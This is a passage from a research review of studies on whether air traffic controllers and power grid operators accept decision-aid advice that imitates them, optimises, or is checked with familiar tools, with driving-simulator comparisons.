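The researchers combined each source with three levels of explanation. The plain display showed only a line for the advised heading. The second display added the solution space diagram, and the third also added text giving the target separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations in both scenarios.

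A simulated agent handled the routine traffic and gave one heading advisory per run. Controllers could carry it out unchanged, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and move the other aircraft, so "acceptance" in Italy measures how much controllers altered the advice. After responding, controllers rated how far they agreed with the advice, how closely it resembled their own solution and how well they understood it.

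| Scenario | Agreement ratings | What controllers did with the advice | Average change to the advised separation, in nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy A | Optimised above personal and group | Mostly carried out optimised advice unchanged and nudged the rest | Personal 1.62, group 1.52, optimised 0.54 |
| Italy B | No overall difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
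| Sweden A | Personal and optimised above group | Mostly carried out personal advice unchanged, often nudged optimised advice, often nudged or reversed group advice | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden B | Personal and group above optimised | Mostly carried out personal and group advice unchanged, often nudged or reversed optimised advice | Largest for optimised |

Only the second Swedish scenario clearly fits the premise. In the first Italian scenario, controllers favoured the optimiser. In the first Swedish scenario, they rated personal and optimised advice about equally, although they changed the optimised advice more.

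The results for group advice are awkward for Donnot and colleagues, because a model trained on the French archive would give group advice. In two of the three scenarios with a clear difference, controllers agreed less with group advice than with the optimiser's. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, drew design guidelines from the project's results. In one, they state that shaping advice to a group's preferences does not increase acceptance or agreement. This slightly overstates the results, since controllers clearly agreed more with group advice than with optimised advice in the second Swedish scenario.

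### How far apart the aircraft would pass

Westin and colleagues suggest that the results conflict partly because the two optimisers gave very different advice. The Italian optimiser's target separation was 6.6 nautical miles in scenario A and 7.7 in scenario B. It advised turns of about 15 degrees, and gave this advice 20 seconds into the run. The Swedish optimiser's targets were 10.7 and 10.5 miles, about twice the five-mile minimum usually required between aircraft at the same level. It gave its advice after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most of the personal models did. In scenario A, the target of a controller who normally aims for eight miles would differ from the Italian optimiser's by 1.4 miles and from the Swedish one's by 2.7.

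The researchers split the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their habitual separations were to the optimiser's target. In the second Italian scenario, with the text explanation, controllers in the closer half typically left the advised separation unchanged (a median change of zero). The farther half changed it by a median of 2.57 miles and accepted the advice significantly less. In the second Swedish scenario, with the same display, both halves reduced the separation, the closer half by a median of 1.05 miles and the farther half by 3.24 miles.

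The comparisons covered seven measures, two scenarios, two sites and three displays, which makes 84 tests. About four would reach significance by chance, but eleven did, at least nine of them in the expected direction. Controllers therefore probably respond better to an optimiser that uses the distance they consider comfortable, although any single significant difference may be due to chance.

Preferred separation explains differences between controllers better than it explains differences between scenarios. The optimiser did better in the first Italian scenario, where half the controllers had habits more than about 2.4 miles from its target, than in the second, where half were within about one mile of it. Controllers in the first scenario changed the optimiser's separation by only half a mile on average, even though many had left quite different distances when working by hand, so a habit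 in an operator's records is not always a preference the operator will insist on. They may have accepted the optimiser's separation because they liked its early, gentle turns.

In all three scenarios with a clear result, controllers agreed most with the kind of advice they rated most like their own solutions. In the first Italian scenario, that was the optimised advice rather than the "personal" advice. Controllers rated agreement and similarity at the same time, so those who liked a solution may have been more likely to rate it as similar to their own. But the personal models may also have wrongly predicted what some controllers would do.

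Six solutions per conflict is a small sample for building a model. Suppose a controller turns aircraft A 70 per cent of the time and aircraft B 30 per cent. Six recorded solutions will split evenly 19 per cent of the time and show a majority for B 7 per cent of the time, so in about a quarter of cases the controller's usual choice can't be identified from the record. Westin and colleagues found that a few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied their choice of aircraft, turn direction or separation. For some controllers, the personal advice resembled the optimised or group advice, which would have reduced any difference between them.

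The Swedish trial was not a repeat of the Italian one, because the optimisers differed. Together, the trials show that the label "optimised" predicts little about how controllers will react. Grid dispatchers also work with GridOptions, an optimiser, so operators do not refuse such tools on principle. A more accurate premise is that operators resist an optimiser to the extent that its solutions look wrong to them.

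This revision weakens the case for imitation, because designers can make an optimiser's solutions look right without copying anyone's decisions. Westin and colleagues propose letting controllers tune some of the optimiser's settings, starting with separation, which they consider the most promising. The optimiser would then search for the shortest detour that keeps the aircraft as far apart as that controller likes. Designers can estimate a controller's average separation from 36 hand-solved conflicts much more reliably than a full model of that controller's choices, because the average is a single number. Tuning separation would not satisfy everyone, since some controllers care more about which aircraft moves.

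### Explaining the optimiser instead

MAHALO gives little support to the idea that showing operators the reasoning behind optimised advice, without changing the advice, makes them more likely to accept it. The level of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, and responses tended to be less favourable as explanation increased. In the second Italian scenario, fuller explanations raised agreement with group advice but lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice.

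This is probably because the fuller displays exposed differences between the aid's target and the controller's own preference. A controller who sees only a line for a new heading may assume that the aircraft will pass at a comfortable distance. If a text gives the distance as 10.5 miles, a controller who prefers eight can see that the aid is using a different target. As explanation increased, controllers whose habits were close to the optimiser's target responded to its advice at least as well as before, while the others generally responded worse.

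Explanation could also expose faults in copied advice. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes how a controller might reject a familiar solution after a fuller display shows that it is inefficient. The survey presents this as a finding of a 2020 MAHALO paper, but that paper set out the project's theory before the trials. The drop in agreement with personal advice in Italy is at least compatible with this idea.

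Westin had already noted in his thesis that operators may struggle with a system because its reasoning differs from their own, as well as because it is hidden. An explanation can reveal the reasoning, but it doesn't remove the difference and may make it more noticeable. If it does, lower agreement is a sign that the explanation worked. Westin and colleagues argue that explanations should help controllers decide whether advice suits the situation, which sometimes means helping them reject it.

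MAHALO was also a limited test of explanation, because its fullest display showed the separation the advice aimed for but not why that separation was better than the controller's usual one. Westin and colleagues recommend that future systems give that reason when their advice differs from what the operator would do.

#### Showing what the optimiser tried

ARTIMATION, another European project, studied explanation with advice that came entirely from an optimiser. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, used a genetic algorithm, which improves a collection of candidate solutions over many rounds:

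1. Each candidate is a set of routes for all the aircraft in the conflict.
2. The algorithm scores each candidate on how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are and how many changes of direction they require.
3. It keeps mostly the best candidates, along with some weaker ones so that it continues to explore different solutions.
4. It alters and recombines the survivors to make the next round of candidates.

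The researchers presented the winning solution in three ways. The "black box" display showed the advised routes, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe routes and red areas where it had found conflicts. The storyboard showed the solution as a timeline, with a less efficient alternative and a last workable solution in case the controller delayed.

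Eleven experts, most of them instructors, and ten students near the end of their training took part. They watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for up to a minute and then drew the solution they would use. They rated the black box as significantly more acceptable than the other two displays. In interviews, all 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred it.

The extra information did not even help participants understand why the algorithm had chosen its solution. Hurter and colleagues report average understanding scores of 4.33 out of 5 for both the black box and the heat map and 4.22 for the storyboard in easy scenarios, and 3.44 for all three in hard ones. The experts liked the black box because it was simple and let them decide faster. Despite its name, it also showed the resulting separation and every instruction the controller would need to issue.

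Some of the experts' objections were about the algorithm's goal. It tended to move few aircraft, whereas experienced controllers said they would sometimes change several routes so that no single flight took too much of the delay. A heat map of rejected routes cannot settle a disagreement about whether to share out delays. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, report that some participants rejected valid solutions simply because they did not match how they made decisions.

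Experts generally judged the algorithm's solution by whether it improved on their own. Students treated the two solutions as equals, and they most often began to doubt their own when the two differed. A mismatch can therefore lead experts to reject good advice, while novices may abandon a good plan.

A later paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), compared the heat map with the black box, apparently using data from the same 21 people. Electrical recordings from the scalp suggested a slightly lower mental workload with the heat map. The paper also reports that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map than without it, but Hurter and colleagues found the opposite from the same two questionnaire items. The experts interviewed clearly favoured the black box, which fits the earlier result better. Until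 somebody reconciles the two analyses, the ratings are weak evidence for either display.

#### When controllers want an explanation

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries about an imaginary aid that proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. For each of 11 situations, the controllers said whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

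All eight controllers would accept advice that matched their own assessment. Seven would need no explanation for it, and the eighth wanted one available on demand. Only half wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the advice. One controller saw no use for an explanation after rejecting the advice, while another thought it could completely change a decision. Five considered explanations unnecessary when they doubted the system itself, and one of those five expected to be sceptical of anything the system offered.

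Demand for explanations was much higher away from live traffic. All eight wanted them for writing reports, seven for justifying a decision to a supervisor and six for learning from the aid. The group was small and the system imaginary, but the answers fit the ARTIMATION experts' preference for the quickest display. They also pose a problem for designers who hope to replace familiarity with explanation. An explanation is most useful when the aid and the controller disagree, but then many controllers would rather carry out their own plan than study the aid's reasons.

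Controllers in another project wanted brief, optional explanations. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held in 2023 and 2024 with eight expert instructors. The workshops helped to design CODA, an assistant that can take over routine tasks but leaves conflicts to the controller. The instructors complained when they could not see what the assistant was doing. But they wanted short cues when a task passed between controller and assistant, with details available if they chose to look, and one warned against losing time by checking.

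The instructors also worried about having enough time to intervene. An early version gave them five seconds to veto an action, but they found this much too short and suggested 10 or 15. Controllers might set different limits for resolving conflicts, because mistakes in that task matter more and a delay can rule out solutions.

Designers can also choose a planning method that needs less explanation, as with the rule-based agent Mallard. According to Kent and colleagues, rule-based systems rarely check whether their plans stay safe when conditions are uncertain, so Mallard simulates uncertain outcomes while it searches for a solution. Controllers might disagree with some of its rules, but they could identify which ones.

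### Balancing familiarity and efficiency

An aid can offer a compromise between a controller's usual solution and the most efficient one. Guleria and colleagues, who had earlier trained models to predict controllers' manoeuvres, studied such compromises. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes the three kinds of advisory they compared. The conformal advisory followed the controller's typical behaviour as closely as possible, the optimal one minimised travel time, and the balanced one fell between them.

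To find the balanced advisory, the method generates several solutions between the two extremes. It gives each one a score for conformance and a score for optimality, then combines them using a balancing factor. If *w* is the weight on conformance, the combined score is

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{conformance} + (1-w) \times \text{optimality}.$$

The aid recommends the solution with the highest score. Suppose three candidates all keep the aircraft safely apart. The first is exactly what the controller would do but takes a long detour, the third is the most efficient but unfamiliar, and the second is a compromise between them.

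| Candidate | Conformance | Optimality | Score at *w* = 0.2 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual solution | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.70 | **0.88** |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.78 | **0.75** | 0.72 |
| Most efficient solution | 0.2 | 1.0 | **0.84** | 0.60 | 0.36 |

With equal weights, the aid recommends the compromise. With a weight of 0.8 on conformance, it recommends the usual solution, and with a weight of 0.2, the most efficient one.

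Controllers in the study favoured the conformal advisory most, with the balanced one close behind, and accepted the optimal one less. This fits the third premise more clearly than the mixed results from MAHALO. However, the survey reports only the order of preference, without acceptance rates or the number of controllers. Minimising travel time is also just one possible objective, and an optimiser that kept the aircraft farther apart or reduced later monitoring might have been more popular.

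If controllers like a balanced solution almost as much as their own, designers can gain efficiency while losing little acceptance. However, the weight *w* makes the choice between the two look more precise than it is. Suppose the usual solution adds 60 seconds to the flight, the compromise adds 20 and the most efficient solution adds none. The optimality scores in the table assume that a 100-second delay scores zero. If designers set the zero at 300 seconds instead, the scores become 0.80, 0.93 and 1.00. With equal weights, the usual solution then scores highest at 0.90, ahead of the compromise at 0.82, although the routes are the same. The designers' choice of scale therefore also sets the balance, less openly than the weight does.

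A weighted sum can also exclude a useful compromise. If the compromise had an optimality of 0.6 instead of 0.8, it would not be selected at any value of *w*, because one of the two extremes would always score higher. Controllers might still prefer it to both. Some disagreements have no solution in between. If the controller would turn one aircraft and the optimiser would turn the other, turning each aircraft half as far is a third strategy that neither of them chose.

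The guidelines in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* recommend that a system optimise rather than only mimic the controller. The system should take the controller's preferences into account where feasible and explain why its solution is better when it departs from them. In practice, an aid could recommend the usual solution when the optimiser's saving is small and a different one only when the saving is large. Controllers would then get few enough explanations for each to be worth their time.

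### Moving from copied to optimised advice

Westin's proposal to use resemblance temporarily amounts to lowering *w* over time. The survey supports this as a way to get controllers to use an aid before they trust it.

Controllers are also likely to change, according to the survey, which cites research in which people adapted their decisions to AI systems, particularly when the systems decided better than they did. A controller who regularly sees a slightly shorter route might start to choose it unprompted. A personal model that learned from these newer decisions would also move towards the optimiser's solution, reducing the conflict between familiarity and efficiency.

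No study in the survey tested such a shift over weeks or months, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would go smoothly. From early agreement, the controller learns that the aid can reproduce his or her judgement, but learns little about whether the aid's judgement is good when it differs.

After an early period of several months in which the advice always matches their plans, controllers may stop checking it closely, just as the aid begins to recommend things they would not have done. The survey warns that a system designed for high acceptance can become too persuasive, a problem it says air traffic research has largely neglected. Telling controllers about the planned change would reduce this risk and be more honest. It might also weaken the effect of the early period, if controllers began to suspect that each recommendation might be the first to differ from their own methods.

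The change might not feel gradual either. In the example above, the aid recommends the usual solution until *w* falls to 0.57, then switches to the compromise, and at 0.29 switches to the most efficient solution. The weight can fall smoothly over a year while the controller sees no change for months and then a sudden one. With many candidates between the extremes, the steps would be smaller, but a switch from turning one aircraft to turning the other would still be abrupt. Controllers would also find the aid harder to predict if its advice for the same traffic changed between January and June.

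Predictability also matters to regulators. The survey notes that a system that keeps adapting to its user needs continuous verification, because approving the first version does not show that later versions are safe. A schedule with a few fixed stages would be easier to certify than a model that changes every week, because engineers could test each stage before anyone used it.

Experienced controllers may be the least willing to accept unfamiliar advice. The survey describes two controllers whom Guleria and colleagues compared in an earlier study. One was highly consistent and accepted another controller's solution only when it looked identical to his or her own. The other had less radar experience and sometimes adopted the first controller's solutions when they seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the ARTIMATION experts and students differed similarly.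 If the pattern holds, familiar advice would matter most to experienced controllers, while newer controllers might accept good optimised advice from the start.

An aid that repeats the controller's own solutions saves little fuel or time, so using one for a long introductory period also delays most of the benefit that an airline or air traffic agency would get from an optimiser. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how badly controllers would receive the optimiser without that introduction. In the MAHALO trials, controllers sometimes received it very well when they first used it, so designers should try a well-tuned optimiser with controllers before building an aid that imitates them.

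## Checking advice with familiar tools

An operator might accept even an unfamiliar remedy after testing it in a simulator they use every day. This is one of two reasons Donnot and colleagues gave for expecting dispatchers to accept copied advice, and it is the fourth premise of the argument. The best example in a working control room is the optimiser GridOptions. No experiment seems to have measured how much familiar tools raise acceptance.

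### Three kinds of familiarity

A dispatcher may be familiar with the recommended action, the tool that displays it or the tool that verifies it. One aid might recommend splitting a substation in a way nobody has tried, but draw the result in the control system's usual style and let the dispatcher check it in the everyday simulator. Another might recommend a routine action, but display it on an unfamiliar screen and verify it with its own software. The fourth premise concerns only the tool that verifies the advice.

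Everett Rogers held that people adopt an innovation more readily when it is compatible with their values, past experience and needs. All three kinds of familiarity can contribute to compatibility. For example, a familiar action fits the way dispatchers solve problems, and familiar tools fit their working routine. Rogers also held that people adopt an innovation more readily when they can try it on a small scale, which he called trialability. A simulator, familiar or not, offers this for every recommendation, because the dispatcher can see the effect without affecting the grid.

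In Fred Davis's 1989 technology acceptance model, people use a system if they expect it to be useful and easy to use. Familiar displays and checking tools mostly affect ease of use. Davis studied office software and found that use was more closely linked to expected usefulness than to expected ease. If the same holds in control rooms, a familiar simulator will not be enough to get dispatchers to use an aid whose advice is no better than their own plans. A familiar tool also may not be easy to use, since a dispatcher can know a simulator well and still have no time to run it.

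### The procedure proposed for RTE

Donnot and colleagues designed a scheme for the French grid that uses two learned models. One predicts where dispatchers would look for a remedy, and the other estimates line currents much faster than a simulator can.

1. Standard tools test whether the grid meets the N-1 criterion. The fast model can first pick out the failures most likely to cause an overload.
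2. If there is a problem, the imitation model names the substation where a switching action is most promising.
3. A program lists every action possible in that substation, and the fast model estimates whether any of them would remove the overload.
4. The established simulator checks the promising action in detail, both for the original overload and for new trouble elsewhere. Other models check how the grid behaves during the change.
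5. The dispatcher sees the action and decides whether to take it. If the search finds nothing, the dispatcher learns that this substation is probably a dead end and chooses another remedy.

The third step must be fast because a substation can be arranged in many ways. One with eight connections, each of which can go to either of two busbars (the conductors that join the connections), has 2⁸/2 = 128 different arrangements. On a small test grid, the simulator took 1,432 seconds to run 2,500 N-1 checks and the neural network took three. At those rates, 128 checks would take 73 seconds in the simulator and about 0.15 seconds in the neural network. But the French grid is far larger, and the neural network tested on it could handle only disconnected lines, not rearranged substations.

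In the fourth step, the simulator screens out remedies that fail, so a bad prediction from the imitation model mostly wastes computing time. The dispatcher can therefore rely on the simulator, as for any other plan, without having to believe that the model learned good practice from an incomplete archive.

Operators have good reason to rely on familiar tools. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, describe how American operators mentally estimate the effect of a failure and then compare their estimate with the computer's answer. In one example, two parallel lines each carry 70 per cent of their limit. The operator expects that losing one would push the other to 140 per cent, and the program calculates 134.8 per cent. Operators learn from years of such comparisons when to believe the program, but they have no such experience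 with a new aid.

But the simulator can check only the actions that reach it. Suppose a line's limit is 1,000 amperes and the fast model is wrong by 2 per cent. If a remedy would leave 1,010 amperes on the line and the model estimates 990, simulation reveals the mistake. If another remedy would leave 985 and the model estimates 1,005, the program discards a good remedy without simulating it. The simulator also never tests remedies in a substation that the imitation model fails to name. Advice that a substation offers no remedy therefore depends on the learned models, though a dispatcher may trust it as much as a simulated result.

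### What the simulator cannot catch

When a recommended action has already passed a check in a simulator, a dispatcher who tests it in the same simulator will usually get the same result. The second run can show more detail or reveal that the grid has changed since the first check, but it cannot expose an error in the simulator or its data.

Anderson and colleagues list several such errors. The usual program for N-1 checks calculates the steady flows after a component fails and assumes that the grid reaches that state safely. But losing a large generator can cause swings that disconnect other units. The program also generally leaves in service any equipment that the first failure would trip, so it can miss a cascade. Donnot and colleagues' additional models of the grid's behaviour over time would catch some of these problems.

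Wrong input data are harder to catch. In his design thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) describes an overload that occurred while he was observing operators at TenneT. A line reached 110 and then 120 per cent of its limit, although the forecast had shown no problem. A power plant that had declared it would produce nothing was producing 70 megawatts. Even a perfect simulator would have shown the grid as safe if it had used that forecast.

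The operator relied on live measurements and his usual study tool, which he used to test options he had to think of himself. He first tested two ways of rerouting the current and found that neither was enough. He then tested isolating part of the grid, which relieved the line but left the area without N-1 security. He accepted that risk while he arranged for two producers to cut their output.

The simulator also cannot show whether a worn breaker will move. Anderson and colleagues write that engineers' models treat components with the same rating as identical, whereas operators know each one by its sound, vibration or the resistance of its crank handle. Donnot and colleagues hoped that imitating operators would capture such knowledge, but their program lists every possible action in the chosen substation, even those using a breaker that dispatchers avoid. Such an action would pass the simulator's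 check if the resulting flows were safe, so the dispatcher would still have to recognise the problem.

### GridOptions

TenneT's operators use GridOptions even though it does not copy them, which challenges the argument that aids should copy operators. Viebahn and colleagues, its developers, describe a first version that covered nine substations and planned each day's topology the evening before. A quick approximate calculation tests all the permitted topologies. An optimiser then combines them into strategies for the whole day, balancing line loading against the number and complexity of switching actions, and keeps 20 to 30 strategies that differ in the substations they use. TenneT's existing commercial simulator calculates the flows that operators see.

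This divides the work as the French scheme does, but with an optimiser instead of the imitation model. The display is new, but its substation drawings match those in the existing control system, and its flow tables resemble ones that operators use in a European planning process.

GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against each strategy. For every hour, a table shows the heaviest line loading with all components in service and after the loss of any one component (the N-1 criterion). It also shows the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers (the switches that join busbars). In one example, leaving all the couplers closed requires no switching but leaves lines overloaded for many hours under the N-1 criterion. Another strategy removes all but one of these overloads, and the operator can weigh the extra switching against the safer flows. The usual acceptance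 rate would make little sense here, because it would count picking one strategy out of 20 as rejecting the aid 19 times.

Familiar checking tools did not make unfamiliar strategies easy to use. The developers found that a new set of strategies every day could overload operators, who must understand a strategy thoroughly before applying it. Computing a new set also took too long. They therefore deployed the tool with a short, fixed list, to be updated perhaps once a month after discussion with operators. Operators could learn the optimiser's solutions by seeing them repeatedly, so the optimiser did not have to copy theirs. However, a fixed list may leave out the best strategy for a particular day.

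### What eight operators can show

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025). Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered a questionnaire about trust. Three of them later completed broader tasks and rated the tool's usability and workload.

| Measure | Score from 0 to 100 | Operators |
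|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |

Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The trust questionnaire was mostly about AI decision aids in general. Operators were neutral about relying on AI but positive about its potential to support their work.

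On the usability questionnaire, the three operators rated GridOptions highly on everything except whether it was "well integrated", which they scored at 3 or 4 out of 5. The overall score can hide such a weakness, since a 3 for integration and the best possible answers to the other nine statements would still give a score of 95. The standard wording is about whether the functions within a system fit together, so the rating is only indirect evidence of how well GridOptions fits with other tools. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say directly that it is a standalone tool that TenneT needs to integrate with the rest of the control room.

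Eight people can reveal serious usability problems. If a problem would affect one operator in four, the chance that at least one of eight randomly chosen operators would run into it is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90 per cent. With three operators, it is 58 per cent. The researchers chose two of these three for their excellent results on the first tasks, so the three were not a random sample. A workload of zero also suggests the session was much easier than a busy shift.

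The study covered every user at the time, so it describes that group well. It cannot show that familiar checking tools caused the high scores, because nobody used GridOptions with a different simulator. The researchers, some of whom work for TenneT, included no poor recommendations, so the scores also do not show whether operators would notice one. Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches a strategy required. This saves time, but it means operators can check familiar actions less than unfamiliar ones.

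### A recommender that was slow to check

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tested ACAT, a prototype aid that uses a neural network to recommend remedies for problems that losing a component would cause. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) reports results from seven scenarios in a replica control room, with and without the aid. The test had only one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of control room operation (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, 2022).

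With ACAT, the participant was slower than on his first attempt without it in four scenarios and faster in three. He already remembered a solution in one of those three. He removed all the violations in most scenarios both with and without ACAT. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written operating procedures.

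He could test any of ACAT's recommendations in a widely used simulator before carrying it out on a second console that represented the real grid, but he still did not use ACAT much. He said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself, partly because it identified locations by the grid model's bus numbers instead of substation names. ACAT also recommended cutting off customers' supply far too often. Operators do this only as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without it.

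ACAT seems to have helped in one scenario. The participant's final solution changed the grid about half as much as his first solution without the aid, but it took him 918 seconds instead of 468, and he ran more checks. His trust stayed low. He had also seen the scenario before, so the better solution may have come from practice.

In another scenario, a participant lost the benefit of checking his solution. With ACAT available, he found a solution that removed every violation in the simulator. He was confident that he did not need one of its steps, so he left it out on the "real" console without testing the shorter solution, and violations remained.

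### Which tools controllers took up

The US Federal Aviation Administration's experience suggests that a familiar display can even hinder acceptance of a tool. Meyer's *Controller Acceptance of New Air Traffic Control (ATC) Automation* reports that controllers had received three new decision aids by 2002. Meyer was a controller with more than 20 years' experience who worked on the agency's modernisation programme, and the paper gives his own views.

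| Tool | Information for the controller | Where it appeared | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| URET | Conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, and the effect of proposed route changes | Separate display | Well accepted |
| TMA | How long to delay each arriving aircraft | List on the radar display | Mixed |
| pFAST | A runway and a place in the landing order for each aircraft | Beside the aircraft on the radar display | Agency stopped deployment |

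A familiar display was not enough for pFAST, which failed even though its advice appeared exactly where controllers were already looking. Meyer thinks that the more a tool seemed to have made the decision for controllers, the less willing they were to accept it. He adds that controllers expect everything on the radar display to be right, so they are quicker to reject a tool that puts wrong advice there. The agency also judged pFAST's technology immature, and controllers complained that its landing order was "not the way controllers would do it". Any of these could explain its failure.

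Controllers in Southern California found pFAST's information useful without its decisions, and the agency moved that information to separate displays. Similarly, URET was partly a checking tool from the start, because it let controllers test their own route changes.

The closest thing to a comparison of familiar and unfamiliar practice comes from TMA. Control centres that already managed arrivals by time readily accepted TMA's advice unless it was clearly wrong. Centres that spaced aircraft by distance resisted it, because using the tool meant changing how they worked. This fits Rogers's idea of compatibility, but it concerns a familiar method of work more than a familiar tool. The centres may also have differed in other ways, and Meyer gives no figures.

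Involving users in the design did not guarantee acceptance either. Some controllers helped design pFAST's display and were keen to see it succeed, but their colleagues were not persuaded. TenneT also developed GridOptions with its own operators, so operators elsewhere might like it less.

### Use after deployment

Recent field reports contain little information on how often operators follow advice. The Swiss grid operator Swissgrid (2026) describes a tool that recommended which reserve power to activate when supply and demand did not match. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. The company brought interns into the control room to help raise usage. Between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into an automatic system, whose results operators now check regularly.

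Swissgrid gives no usage figures, and figures from the interns' time would have been poor evidence of acceptance anyway, because the interns were there to get the tool used. The case does support the idea that the effort of using a tool affects its acceptance. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept a forecast more readily if they can adjust it, but that option is little use to an operator who has no time to open the tool.

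Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, found topology optimisers partly developed and in operation at 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States. In most cases a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room operators, so a company's use of an optimiser does not show that its operators would accept advice directly from the software.

The checking tools can also change. TenneT introduced a new platform in April 2026 that runs standard security checks at least ten times faster, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). Faster checks should make it easier to test advice during a shift. But if operators accept advice because they know the simulator well, replacing it could make them accept less advice until they learn to trust the new one.

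### Separating the tool from the advice

The grid aids differ in several kinds of familiarity at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the checking tool.

| Aid | Recommended action | Display | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| French proposal | Familiar location, possibly a new arrangement | Not specified | Dispatchers' usual simulator |
| GridOptions | Optimised, then familiar through repetition | New, with familiar drawings and tables | TenneT's usual simulator |
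| ACAT | Often contrary to normal practice | New, with unfamiliar bus numbers | Widely used simulator with an unfamiliar grid |

A direct test would give all dispatchers the same advice on the same display. Half would check it in their everyday simulator and half in an equally fast and accurate one they had just learned. The advice would include copied and optimised remedies, some of them wrong, to show whether the everyday simulator helps dispatchers judge one kind better than the other.

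## Evidence from radiotherapy, driving and delivery routes

Designers outside control rooms also build systems that copy their users. In a driving simulator, people preferred an automated car that drove the way they thought they drove, although many were wrong about their own driving. Delivery software can learn to plan routes much as people do, but its developers have mostly measured how closely its routes match human ones, not whether people accept them more readily.

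### Which driving style people prefer

An automated car can follow the vehicle ahead closely or leave a wide gap, and both can be safe. Developers often assume the car should drive like its user. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students.

Their method resembled the replays at Shannon. Each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated course and, in a later session, rode as a passenger in four simulated cars. One car replayed the student's own driving, another replayed a different student's, and the other two replayed drives by the researchers, one aggressive and one defensive. The students did not know that their own driving was among the four. In a pilot, people had recognised their driving from quirks such as braking too early on a stiff pedal, so the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks, adjusted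 the controls and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble.

The researchers scored how defensively each car drove from features such as its distance from the car ahead and its speed in turns. After each of four driving tasks, students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Students who preferred another style to their own in at least one task | 9 of 15 |
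| Students who preferred the style they thought closest to their own | 80–93%, depending on the task |
| Students who failed to identify their own style | 46–67%, depending on the task |
| Correlation between preferred style and perceived own style | 0.86 |
| Correlation between perceived own style and actual style | 0.40 |

Overall, students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, but when the four tasks were analyzed separately, only two showed a significant difference. In a task where a slowing car forced a lane change, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. One student, watching a replay of their own driving, complained that the car had left more room than they would have.

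The evidence against copying is weaker than the headline result suggests. The statistical test counted each student several times, so the sample seems larger than 15 people. Six of the 15 also rated their own style highest, or tied for highest, in all four tasks. Someone picking one of the four cars at random in each task would have a 1 in 256 chance of picking their own style every time.

Basu and colleagues link the preference for defensive driving to earlier research in which people wanted lower speeds when somebody else was in control. This may not apply to decision aids, because a controller who approves an advisory is still in charge of the traffic. In the Swedish MAHALO trial, controllers usually reduced the wide separations that the optimiser advised, so they were not asking for extra caution.

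Trust may also affect whether passengers want a car that drives like them. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a survey in which people who already trusted, or somewhat trusted, AI and self-driving cars stood out for wanting a car that matched their own driving. Westin expected resemblance to help most before operators trust an aid, but wary passengers may want a gentler car more than one that drives like them.

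### What people do and what they think they do

Suppose a driver usually stays 1.2 seconds behind the car ahead but believes the gap is about two seconds. A car that learned from recordings of this driver would keep the 1.2-second gap. From the passenger seat, the driver might complain that the car follows too closely and drives nothing like them.

The students' preferences followed how they thought they drove, but an imitation model learns from how people actually drive. Perceived style accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in preferred style (0.86 squared), while actual style accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in perceived style. Students identified their own driving between 33 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent from guessing among four cars.

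This does not prove that self-image causes the preference. Students rated liking and similarity in the same interview, so they may have assumed that a style they liked must be theirs. The similarity ratings in the MAHALO trials have the same weakness. Researchers could test whether liking or perceived similarity comes first by asking people, before they ride in any of the cars, to set the following distance they think they keep.

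Air traffic controllers can be wrong about their own practice too, as Westin found when he asked them about a still picture of a conflict. A similar mistake may help explain why controllers in the first Italian MAHALO scenario thought the optimiser's advice resembled their own solutions more than the "personal" advice did.

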